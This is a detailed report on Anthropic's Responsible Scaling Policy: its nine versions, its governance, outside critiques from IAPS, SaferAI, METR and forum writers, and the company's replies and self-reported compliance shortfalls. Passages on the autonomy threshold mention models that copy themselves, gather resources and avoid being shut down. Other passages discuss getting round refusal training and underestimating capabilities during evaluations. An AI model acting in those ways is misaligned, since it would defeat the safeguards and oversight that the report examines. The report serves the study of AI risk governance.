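# How Anthropic has answered public criticism of its Responsible Scaling Policy

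## The policy, its versions and its critics

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its own systems. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and has issued eight more since. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. A footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

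Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, and its own board has final approval of the text. Outsiders who think the policy is weak, or that the company has broken it, have therefore had to rely largely on public criticism. They have done so since 2023, and Anthropic has answered some of their arguments.

### How the policy worked at first

The early versions were based on an if-then commitment. If a model reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic set in advance, then specified safeguards had to be in place. Anthropic also promised to hold back if the safeguards were not ready in time.

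Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic reasoned that a model like this could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

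To find out whether a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would first run a quick check. It would then run full tests if the model was notably more capable than the last one fully tested, meaning that it had either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. In the full tests, staff had to work out how a realistic attacker might use the model. They also had to test a copy without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, since a thief or a clever user might get round the refusals. If staff could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed it.

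Passing the threshold triggered the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. An AI Safety Level is a numbered set of safeguards, and at the time of version 2.0 all of Anthropic's models were under the milder ASL-2. ASL-3 has two halves:

- The deployment standard concerns misuse by customers and staff. Testers playing the part of attackers had to show that real ones would be highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently.
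- The security standard concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its guards. Anthropic aimed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but left out state programmes that single the company out.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would start with stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a dangerous subject or moving its weights to an isolated network. If stopgaps were not enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any model of equal or greater ability. If a model already in training reached that level, the company would pause the training until it had met the security standard.

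This pause was narrower than the word suggests, because training could resume once Anthropic met the security standard, even if safeguards against misuse still lagged. Anthropic also expected that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". But the policy was strict in another respect. In 2026 Anthropic described its earlier policy as a commitment to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. Many readers had understood it that way, as a unilateral commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic ended that commitment with version 3.0 in February 2026.

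The current policy still covers the danger of a novice with a biological weapon, but it now separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against this danger. In a separate column, it recommends what every frontier developer should be able to demonstrate. It expects to meet that recommendation itself but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For more advanced dangers, Anthropic's commitments fall further short of its recommendations, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

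The meaning of "ASL" has also changed, which can confuse anyone who reads old criticism alongside newer versions of the policy. In version 1.0, the term covered both models and safeguards. From version 2.0, it covered only safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used it to describe protections already in place and no longer to prescribe future ones, because it came to find fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

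### Who runs the policy and who can change it

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of Anthropic's staff, is responsible for the policy day to day. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. The RSO also interprets the policy's wording and, together with the chief executive, decides whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead.

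Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that takes part in Anthropic's governance. Consultation gives the trust less power than a veto would. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice, so critics may first see a change when it is already in force.

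The trust has more say over Risk Reports, which assess risk across Anthropic's models. Anthropic has had to publish them every three to six months since version 3.0. The trust can ask for an external review of a report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

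### The nine versions

The dates and changes below follow the changelog that Anthropic prints at the end of the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New system of capability thresholds and required safeguards; less prescriptive rules for testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
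| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: end of the unilateral pause commitment; start of Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the LTBT to request external reviews and approve reviewers |
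| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Five of the nine versions date from 2026. The third generation breaks with the second in how Anthropic introduces the document. In version 2.0, and again in version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), Anthropic called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the opening of version 3.4, Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

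Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with an AI bot as co-author, linked to it as the current policy on 12 November and found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than the August Risk Report. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a separate public list, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which can change while the policy stays the same. The company grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it removed one goal on 19 October 2026 after completing it early. The goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them.

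### Who criticises the policy

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades AI developers on how they manage risk. The Midas Project, an American non-profit, tracks whether developers keep their safety promises and what they quietly change. Both watchdog groups work mainly from public documents, so they are good at spotting changes in wording but have little means of telling what happens inside a company.

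Evaluators and research institutes are closer to the technical work than the policy's other critics. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that studies how companies and governments might control advanced AI. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic said in version 2.0 that it had designed its policy in the spirit of a framework METR introduced, which makes METR an unusual critic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and further confidential data, which other critics have not seen. In return, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether any redaction mattered to its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already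 crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

The critics also include individual writers, mainly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Many of them share Anthropic's belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they tend to ask whether the policy is strict enough and seldom whether the company needs one. Some publish elsewhere, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), he agreed with several of the chief executive's proposals for legislation but called the standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry "still woefully inadequate".

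By late 2026 the company also faced opponents whom a clearer definition in the RSP would hardly satisfy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

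Coxon's appearance relates to a commitment in the policy. Since at least version 2.0, Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

### Where Anthropic answers

Anthropic publishes its formal answers in posts on its website, in the changelog, and in dated notes on a page about the policy. In one such post, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 and explained its thinking. In these texts, the company explains what changed and often why, but it rarely identifies who had complained. A note of April 2026 is a partial exception. In it, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "readers noted two areas" where the language of version 3.0 could be clearer, but it did not name the readers.

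Anthropic has also made filings for investors since the autumn of 2026. In an amended prospectus of 10 November, it said that it had met the automated-research threshold, which covers models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic employees also answer critics on LessWrong and the EA Forum, often noting that they speak only for themselves, and senior staff give interviews. These replies can be franker than official posts and may address objections that the company never mentions. But they do not bind Anthropic, and one employee's honest, perhaps well-informed, reading of a clause may differ from a colleague's.

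Under version 2.0, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of either the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or the chief executive, then try to clarify the wording in the next update. Their reading of a clause could therefore settle how it applied, at least for a time. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publishes essays on a personal website that mix facts about the company with his own arguments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. It also argues that a halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim a critic can reject without accusing Anthropic of breaking any rule.

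### Sorting the answers

Anthropic has conceded an objection when it admits the fault or makes the change the critic wanted. It has partly conceded when it accepts some of the objection and rejects the rest, for instance by rewriting an unclear sentence while denying that the substance was wrong. It has rejected an objection when it gives a reason for not changing course. An objection is unanswered if no company statement addresses it, even if Anthropic has published on related subjects. A reply from an employee writing in a personal capacity does not count as an answer from the company.

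None of these labels establishes what caused a change. Anthropic may add something to the policy a year after a critic asks for it, but for unrelated reasons. The evidence that criticism led to a change varies considerably, even among the 2026 amendments. For version 3.1, Anthropic credited its readers. For version 3.4, it said it was revising the automated-research threshold because of "further issues that have come up in discussion", without saying whose discussion. For version 3.2, which gave the trust its new powers over external review, Anthropic listed the powers in the changelog but gave no reason for them.

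Anthropic has given reasons for some changes that did not come from critics. For example, it restricted access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports partly because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Much of the outside influence on the policy may also never become public. In version 2.0, Anthropic thanked "many external groups" for guidance on the policy and gave an email address for further suggestions, but it has not published any suggestions sent there.

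## First answers, September 2023 to August 2024

About six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, chief executive Dario Amodei told governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit that the policy was "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". He did not list the faults, but he did address the worry that companies would offer voluntary policies in place of regulation. He called such policies a prototype for regulation and hoped that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes. A colleague posted the speech on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

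*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a forum essay of October 2023, made three main criticisms of the policy: Anthropic had not quantified the risk it would accept, had no systematic way to look for dangers it hadn't thought of, and had kept a weak form of escape clause, wording that lets a developer set its commitments aside if less careful competitors are pressing ahead. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the pause commitment on LessWrong that month in a personal capacity. Over the following year, Anthropic and its staff said a good deal about quantifying risk, less about unknown dangers, and very little about the escape clause.

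### The comparison with government guidance

In March 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a more sympathetic critique. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with guidance that the UK's technology department had issued in October 2023. They called the policy a commendable first step and wanted other companies to copy its plans for a pause. They objected mainly to the thresholds, which they found too vague to verify and probably too high.

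Anderson-Samways and colleagues used the example of the first version's tentative threshold for misuse at ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. A model would reach it when AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. They read this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. In other industries, regulators' limits for an accident of that size range from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion. On these figures, Anthropic's threshold was at least 100 times looser than the most lenient of those limits.

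A relative threshold also changes with the baseline, which is the risk without AI. If advances in biotechnology raised that baseline to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before ASL-4 applied. A less scrupulous company could also pick whichever study gave the highest baseline. The IAPS researchers therefore suggested absolute limits, with the ASL-4 threshold set within the range that other industries treat as the maximum and the ASL-3 threshold about 100 times lower.

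The comparison shows how much risk the words "primary source" could cover, but it does not mean that Anthropic would have accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster. The IAPS figures describe the risk before safeguards, and a model approaching ASL-4 would already have had ASL-3 protections. The researchers also offered their numbers "very tentatively" and thought a government or industry body should set the final ones.

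Anthropic's later versions took up the four main recommendations to very different degrees:

| IAPS recommendation | What later versions did |
|---|---|
| Absolute limits on risk, in numbers | Not adopted: version 2.0 defines its thresholds by what a model can do |
| Separate thresholds for each type of risk | Partly adopted: version 2.0 has thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but no formal one for cyberattacks |
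| A set point at which the company alerts governments | Largely adopted: version 2.0 promises to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection |
| Outside checks on both test methods and test results, from ASL-3 or sooner | Partly adopted: version 2.0 promises to seek expert input and to commission a roughly yearly outside review of procedure; version 3 added external review of some Risk Reports |

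The yearly review in version 2.0 falls well short of what IAPS wanted. It covers only whether staff followed the policy's procedures, not whether their conclusions were right. The promise to notify the government is closer to the recommendation, but IAPS may have had little influence on it. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong in May 2024 that the company was already reporting its safety tests to the US government under its commitments to the White House.

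### What Anthropic said it had learned

Anthropic described the policy's first months in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024. It said the policy had been most useful inside the company, where it gave staff a shared way to discuss timelines, hiring and trade-offs, and raised questions that might otherwise have come up much later. About 8% of employees were by then working on security or related areas. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which fulfilled Amodei's promise at the summit to set up a whistleblower policy before the company reached ASL-3.

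Another team was assigned to challenge the company's own tests. It said testers might not have brought out everything that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, could do. Anthropic passed these concerns to its board and summarised them for the US Commerce Department. The team's challenge is better evidence than the staffing figure because it shows people inside the company questioning a convenient result. But no model had yet reached ASL-3, so Anthropic had not had to stop a release under the policy.

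Anthropic openly described the problems with its tests. Multiple-choice questions were quick to run but didn't look much like real attacks. Trials that compared people using the model with people using a search engine were more realistic, but they took a long time and needed enough participants and a good expert baseline. To test what a model could do on its own, engineers had to build realistic virtual environments and keep the model from doing damage outside them. Even experts on chemical and biological weapons disagreed about which risks mattered most.

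The hardest problem was elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee that testers had found every relevant ability, because better prompts or extra training might always reveal more. It also could not draw a clear line between trying very hard to bring out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. Anthropic hoped to specify more precisely in future versions of the policy how much effort was enough.

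Anthropic also defended deciding, before the tests, which results would count as intolerable. Thresholds set in advance make it harder to relax standards when a product is due, though Anthropic admitted that they might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

Safeguards were hard to specify in advance too. Anthropic thought it was most likely to lose a model's weights through a compromised employee device, so it was moving to temporary access and to requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It expected ASL-3 security to change every part of its employees' daily work. It wanted to state a goal, such as keeping out attackers without state backing, rather than fix a list of controls in advance. It would then require an "attestation" before relying on the safeguards, which would involve a detailed list of controls, review by disinterested experts and approval by the board.

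This is a sensible way to run a security programme when threats keep changing. It helps outsiders less, because they can no longer compare what the company does with a list it published years earlier and must rely on the quality of the attestation. The standard for misuse loosened similarly. At the summit, Amodei had said that a deployed ASL-3 model "must never" produce dangerous weapons information, even when world experts tried to extract it. By version 2.0, the policy required only that attackers be highly unlikely to get such help consistently. The newer standard is lower but more realistic, and Amodei had said that meeting the original one would take research breakthroughs.

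Anthropic committed to some changes more firmly than others. It said it would share an updated policy "soon", and did in October. It intended to bring in more independent checks and was looking for a risk manager. It was only considering other ideas, such as an internal audit function and the use of forecasts in risk assessment. It also restated the policy as five broad commitments, which still included a pause if safeguards were not ready.

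The post names no outside critic, but in it Anthropic in effect conceded that the first policy was ambiguous in places and needed clarification. It also partly conceded the complaint about risk management, since it was building a team to borrow methods from fields such as nuclear security and aerospace. But it did not take up those critics' main demand, that it state an acceptable level of risk. It said only that putting numbers on threats had helped it decide which ones to work on. It also did not address the escape clause or the objection that it tested its models too rarely.

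### Questions under the forum copy

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, posted *Anthropic: Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* on LessWrong the same day. Readers asked about details in the comments, and at least one Anthropic employee replied at length.

One exchange was about "yellow lines". A red line is a capability that calls for stricter safeguards, and a yellow line is an easier test that a model should pass well before it reaches the red line. If a model passed the test, Anthropic had to pause until it had the safeguards ready or had designed new tests showing that the model was still below the red line.

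Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus included an informal forecast. Staff thought that with three more months of work on elicitation and no further pretraining, the model had a 30% chance of passing the yellow line for autonomous behaviour, a 30% chance of passing at least one yellow line for weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the one for cyberattacks. A reader asked how high such a forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as crossed.

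The employee replied that it was reasonable to keep going "basically regardless of the probability", because the yellow lines were already a safety margin and crossing one would trigger a pause anyway. The employee said the forecasts were meant to show where more research was needed, and that people would be tempted to distort them if a high number could stop the company's work. The employee added that readers were putting too much weight on the 30%, since the employee's own forecast was partly a guess about tests that nobody had written yet.

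The point about distortion is a good one, since forecasters who know that a high number will halt their colleagues' project may well choose a lower one. The rest of the reply depends on the size of the margin, and ten days later another senior employee said that Anthropic didn't really know how large it was. Badly designed tests do need replacing, but letting a company respond to a triggered alarm by designing a different test has an obvious weakness, because the people who judge the old test work for the company that wants to continue.

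Another reader wanted to see the policy for anonymous reports and wondered why Anthropic kept it private. The employee answered that publishing a policy does little to show whether a company follows it, and that outsiders might misread it. The reader "mostly" withdrew the suggestion that secrecy was a bad sign, one of the few cases in which a critic publicly shifted position after a reply. The reader also proposed that an external auditor read such policies and publish an opinion, but no employee in the thread took up the idea. Someone else asked where a worried employee could report to the government, and was told that this was a question for governments.

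### Nick Joseph's interview

On 30 May 2024 Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, discussed the policy with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. Wiblin and Harris (2024) published the interview on 22 August as *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*. Joseph stressed that he was not directly responsible for the policy, but he trained the models it was meant to restrict, so his view of how it worked in practice matters.

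Wiblin had asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations about the policy, and the most common was that nothing legally bound Anthropic to it. He added that the policy was full of words like "unlikely" and "substantial", which the company would interpret for itself. Joseph agreed that the criticism was valid and said that the policy relied heavily on people acting in good faith. He pointed to protections for whistleblowers, a team that checked the testing, and the board, which had formally adopted the policy. Above all, he trusted his colleagues, and he said his team would refuse if he told them to train a model in breach of the policy.

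Staff loyalty is a plausible defence against a manager who wants to break the rules quietly. It is much weaker against a change to the rules themselves, because the board can amend the policy and staff will then be following it. Wiblin also brought up OpenAI, whose board had tried to use its formal powers and lost, partly because of the staff's views. Joseph replied that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust really did have the authority to elect board members. But Wiblin was questioning whether such authority holds when the people in a company want something else. OpenAI's staff had helped to defeat a formal safeguard, so a safeguard that consists of staff loyalty can fail in the same way.

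Joseph agreed that he would feel more comfortable with external auditors, but he thought them impractical for the time being because AI had no established auditing profession like the one that checks company accounts. That was fair in 2024, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment two years later suggests that the obstacle was temporary. He also said that the strict requirements would ultimately have to come from regulation. He suggested that outsiders should stop trusting Anthropic if it made a change to the policy that "everyone thought was silly" and that really added risk. A company could make many controversial changes without meeting that standard.

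**Why were the higher levels so vague?** Anthropic had told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that ASL-4 was "not yet defined" because it was too far from existing systems. Joseph explained that people had often named some ability, such as winning at chess, as the sign that a machine had become as intelligent as a human, and they had been wrong. He said that even the ASL-3 tests had been tricky to get right. Anthropic could define a danger better as it got closer, he said, so it would settle the ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model.

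He was probably right that tests written years early would have been poor. But his argument holds only if the company keeps the deadline, and in March 2025 Anthropic dropped the requirement to define the next level's tests in advance. The argument also explains the vague tests better than the lack of any stated limit on risk, because a company can decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows how to measure it.

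On that subject, Joseph separately said that most people who hear "7%" assume someone has calculated it, whereas Anthropic would be relying on the judgement of its security experts. He said nobody had watched 1,000 governments try to steal its models and counted how many succeeded. If the company published precise figures, people would ask how it knew, and it would have no clear answer. This is the most direct reply from the period to the demand from IAPS and the risk-management critics.

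The misunderstanding over the 30% forecast suggests that his worry was realistic. But publishing the number was also useful, because it let a reader ask a precise question and get a precise answer. Joseph himself thought that people working on these risks should estimate them in numbers and discuss them with close colleagues. Wiblin replied that the public and governments might want to know if Anthropic privately thought there was a 1% to 3% chance each year of thieves stealing a dangerous model. Joseph left the point unanswered, saying that it depended on the audience and that he was no expert on communications.

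Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised the first policy in *On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)* (2023), and Wiblin put one of the objections to Joseph, that the safety margin might be too narrow. Anthropic tested a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold margin between the yellow lines, which its warning tests were meant to detect, and real danger. In the worst case, a model could cross a yellow line just after one test and grow almost fourfold before the next. That would leave a margin of only about 1.5 times to cover any ability that testers had failed to elicit.

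Joseph called the size a judgement call. He said the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the gap Anthropic allowed, so the company would test more than once during a leap of that size. That offers some reassurance about how often it tested, but little about how far the tests were from the danger. Joseph admitted that "we don't really know" the distance in effective compute between the yellow and red lines. He said the clearest evidence that the margin was too small would be a model that went straight past both. That evidence would come only after the margin had failed. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval.

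Joseph's most original argument was that the policy put commercial pressure to good use. Anthropic could not sell an ASL-3 model without the right safeguards, so its safety teams had the same sort of deadline as its product teams. Someone from a safety team asked him nearly every week when ASL-3 would arrive. He also liked that the policy held the company to results on safety rather than to how much it spent.

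The incentive he described is real, but the company can get its product out either by finishing the safeguards or by deciding that they were stricter than necessary. Wiblin described a case in which the second would be very tempting. Anthropic would have a model that it must protect from Chinese or Russian state hackers, nobody would know how, and months would pass while less careful competitors moved ahead. Joseph said that Anthropic should then pause, put all its efforts into safety and security, and argue publicly to governments and other companies that the danger was real. He expected that argument to be much more persuasive once the evidence was concrete. He also said that people do not have to follow their incentives.

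Wiblin came away thinking that such policies were a solid step forward but would eventually have to become law and be run by outsiders. When he asked about the escape clause, Joseph called it "a last resort" for an extreme race and denied that it was a loophole for a company that was falling behind, but he gave no test for telling the two apart. In February 2026 Anthropic ended the unilateral pause commitment by amending the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the text had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

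## The October 2024 rewrite and the compliance shortfalls Anthropic reported

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, five months after Anthropic published its reflections on the first version. With it, Anthropic released the results of a review of its own compliance, which found four cases where the company fell short of "the full letter" of the policy's requirements. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

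Anthropic did not have to tell the public about the compliance shortfalls. Version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report deficiencies only to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, once a quarter. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to periodically publish information about possible breaches, which gave outsiders a source of evidence they had lacked under the first policy.

### The four shortfalls

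The smallest shortfall was that Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days late. In version 1.0, it had promised to test its models at least every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic said staff had used the time to improve elicitation, which made the results better.

The three-day delay was minor, but Anthropic responded by doubling the testing interval from three months to six. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. That is plausible, though a three-day delay is weak evidence for it. The change also ran counter to critics who already thought Anthropic tested too rarely.

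The next shortfall concerned autonomy, a model's ability to act without human help. Version 1.0 tied the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy to a score on five tasks in an appendix, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. In its latest round of testing, Anthropic used different tasks, which it believed were a better test of the same level of difficulty. It conceded only that "an ambiguity" in the policy could be read as also requiring it to amend the policy.

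The old text supports that reading more strongly than Anthropic's wording suggests. Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change, but it had also given "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of a policy update. The board had to approve updates, and they had to appear in the document before they took effect. When explaining the new system, Anthropic called it more practical than having the board "pre-approve evaluations". Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity by dropping the list of tasks.

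Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, although Anthropic had promised to use methods close to the best it knew. They did not use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, or best-of-N sampling, in which it answers several times and testers keep the best attempt. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its testers had substantially underestimated the models. It said that it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and that staff now tracked them systematically.

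This shortfall bears most directly on safety, because a weak test gives a reassuring result even if the model is dangerous. An ordinary user can apply both of the missing techniques, and Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much the techniques would have raised the scores. Version 2.0 also removed the old rule's 1% limit, which had counted any ability that testers could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Staff must now match the effort they would expect from a realistic attacker.

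The last shortfall concerned the sixfold safety buffer between the warning tests and real danger. Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain, which it did not name, to provide that buffer. It said no current technique could predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered this safe enough while models' abilities improved smoothly with scale, but admitted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and asked staff for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round of testing.

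Outsiders had raised issues similar to two of these problems before Anthropic disclosed them. Mowshowitz had questioned the size of the buffer in 2023, and Nick Joseph had admitted in the 80,000 Hours interview that Anthropic didn't really know its size. In May 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic: Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* was confused because the new "yellow lines" sounded like the tests that defined ASL-3 in version 1.0. The commenter guessed that the red line was now the real ASL-3 threshold and that the yellow line was supposed to be at least sixfold below it.

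Another forum writer, apparently while version 1.0 was still in force, based an accusation on that confusion. The writer understood the policy to mean that a model that passed half the autonomy tasks had reached ASL-3, but in its May test report Anthropic treated the same score as an early warning. The writer thought the old threshold might well be too low and wanted Anthropic to change it by formal amendment. The complaint is close to what Anthropic later disclosed, although the writer objected to how Anthropic interpreted the score and Anthropic admitted to changing the tasks. Nobody outside the company seems to have raised the late tests or the missing techniques, which outsiders could hardly have known about. Anthropic presented all four shortfalls as findings of its own review and did not credit any critic.

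Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It changed the rules on the three-month interval, the autonomy tasks and the buffer to suit what its staff had done. There is a good case for changing the buffer, because a promised margin that nobody can measure gives false comfort. That case doesn't extend to the interval, which anyone could check.

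### What Anthropic changed, and why

The biggest change was in how Anthropic decides that a model doesn't yet need stricter safeguards. Version 1.0 relied on warning tests that would trigger a set response, and it specified a pass mark for the autonomy tests. Under version 2.0, staff write a Capability Report that makes an "affirmative case", with evidence, that the model is still far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be triggered long before a model was dangerous. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

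The report must explain why the tests came out as they did and rule out faults in their design. Staff must also make a compelling case that they have not overlooked any route to disaster that carries substantial risk. This partly answers the complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that Anthropic had no systematic way to look for unknown dangers, but staff make the case one threshold at a time and may miss a danger that fits none of them.

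The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the case is good enough. They normally use expert feedback to improve later reports, though on high-stakes questions they "will likely" seek it before they decide. Before deploying the model, they must share their decision and the report with the board and the trust.

Anthropic also changed what would trigger ASL-3. It had meant the old autonomy threshold to catch early signs that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the old trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about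 the threats, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The changelog gave no evidence for this change of mind.

In its place, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defined the acceleration as two years' worth of average progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. To put a number on it, the company multiplied its estimates of three yearly gains:

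- 4.2 times from more computing power
- 2.8 times from better algorithms
- 3 times from improvements after training

Multiplying the three figures gives progress of about 35 times a year, or roughly 1,000 times (35²) over two years. Anthropic called the last figure, a factor of 3 for improvements after training, an informal estimate. If that factor were 2, the threshold would fall to about 550 times.

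The requirements for the safeguards also became less specific. For ASL-3, Anthropic had expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get dangerous help from a model. It had also promised to keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. In version 2.0, it stated the result the safeguards must achieve and expressly declined to set the number of hours or the pass mark, so that it could adapt as it learned more.

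Anthropic moved much of the missing detail to a web page about the policy, which described plans for four layers of protection against misuse, including filters that check conversations live and slower monitoring afterwards. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for thieves. The descriptions are quite informative, but Anthropic labelled them non-binding, so it could abandon any of these plans without breaking the policy.

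### SaferAI's charge and the forum's objections

SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific with experience, and it called the update a step backwards. It argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, leaving the public to trust the company to act properly. For example, the old autonomy threshold was a 50% success rate on listed tasks, while the new one was the ability to automate a junior researcher's work. SaferAI feared that Anthropic would change its standards as its models improved and competition grew.

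A commenter raised this charge in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and asked whether others agreed. Another replied that the new threshold for AI research was much higher than the old trigger and the standard against misuse was somewhat weaker. The security standard, they said, was no weaker, but it was vague in both versions. They considered the new policy vaguer overall, but said the old one had never really had precise thresholds, since Anthropic had called the autonomy tasks illustrative.

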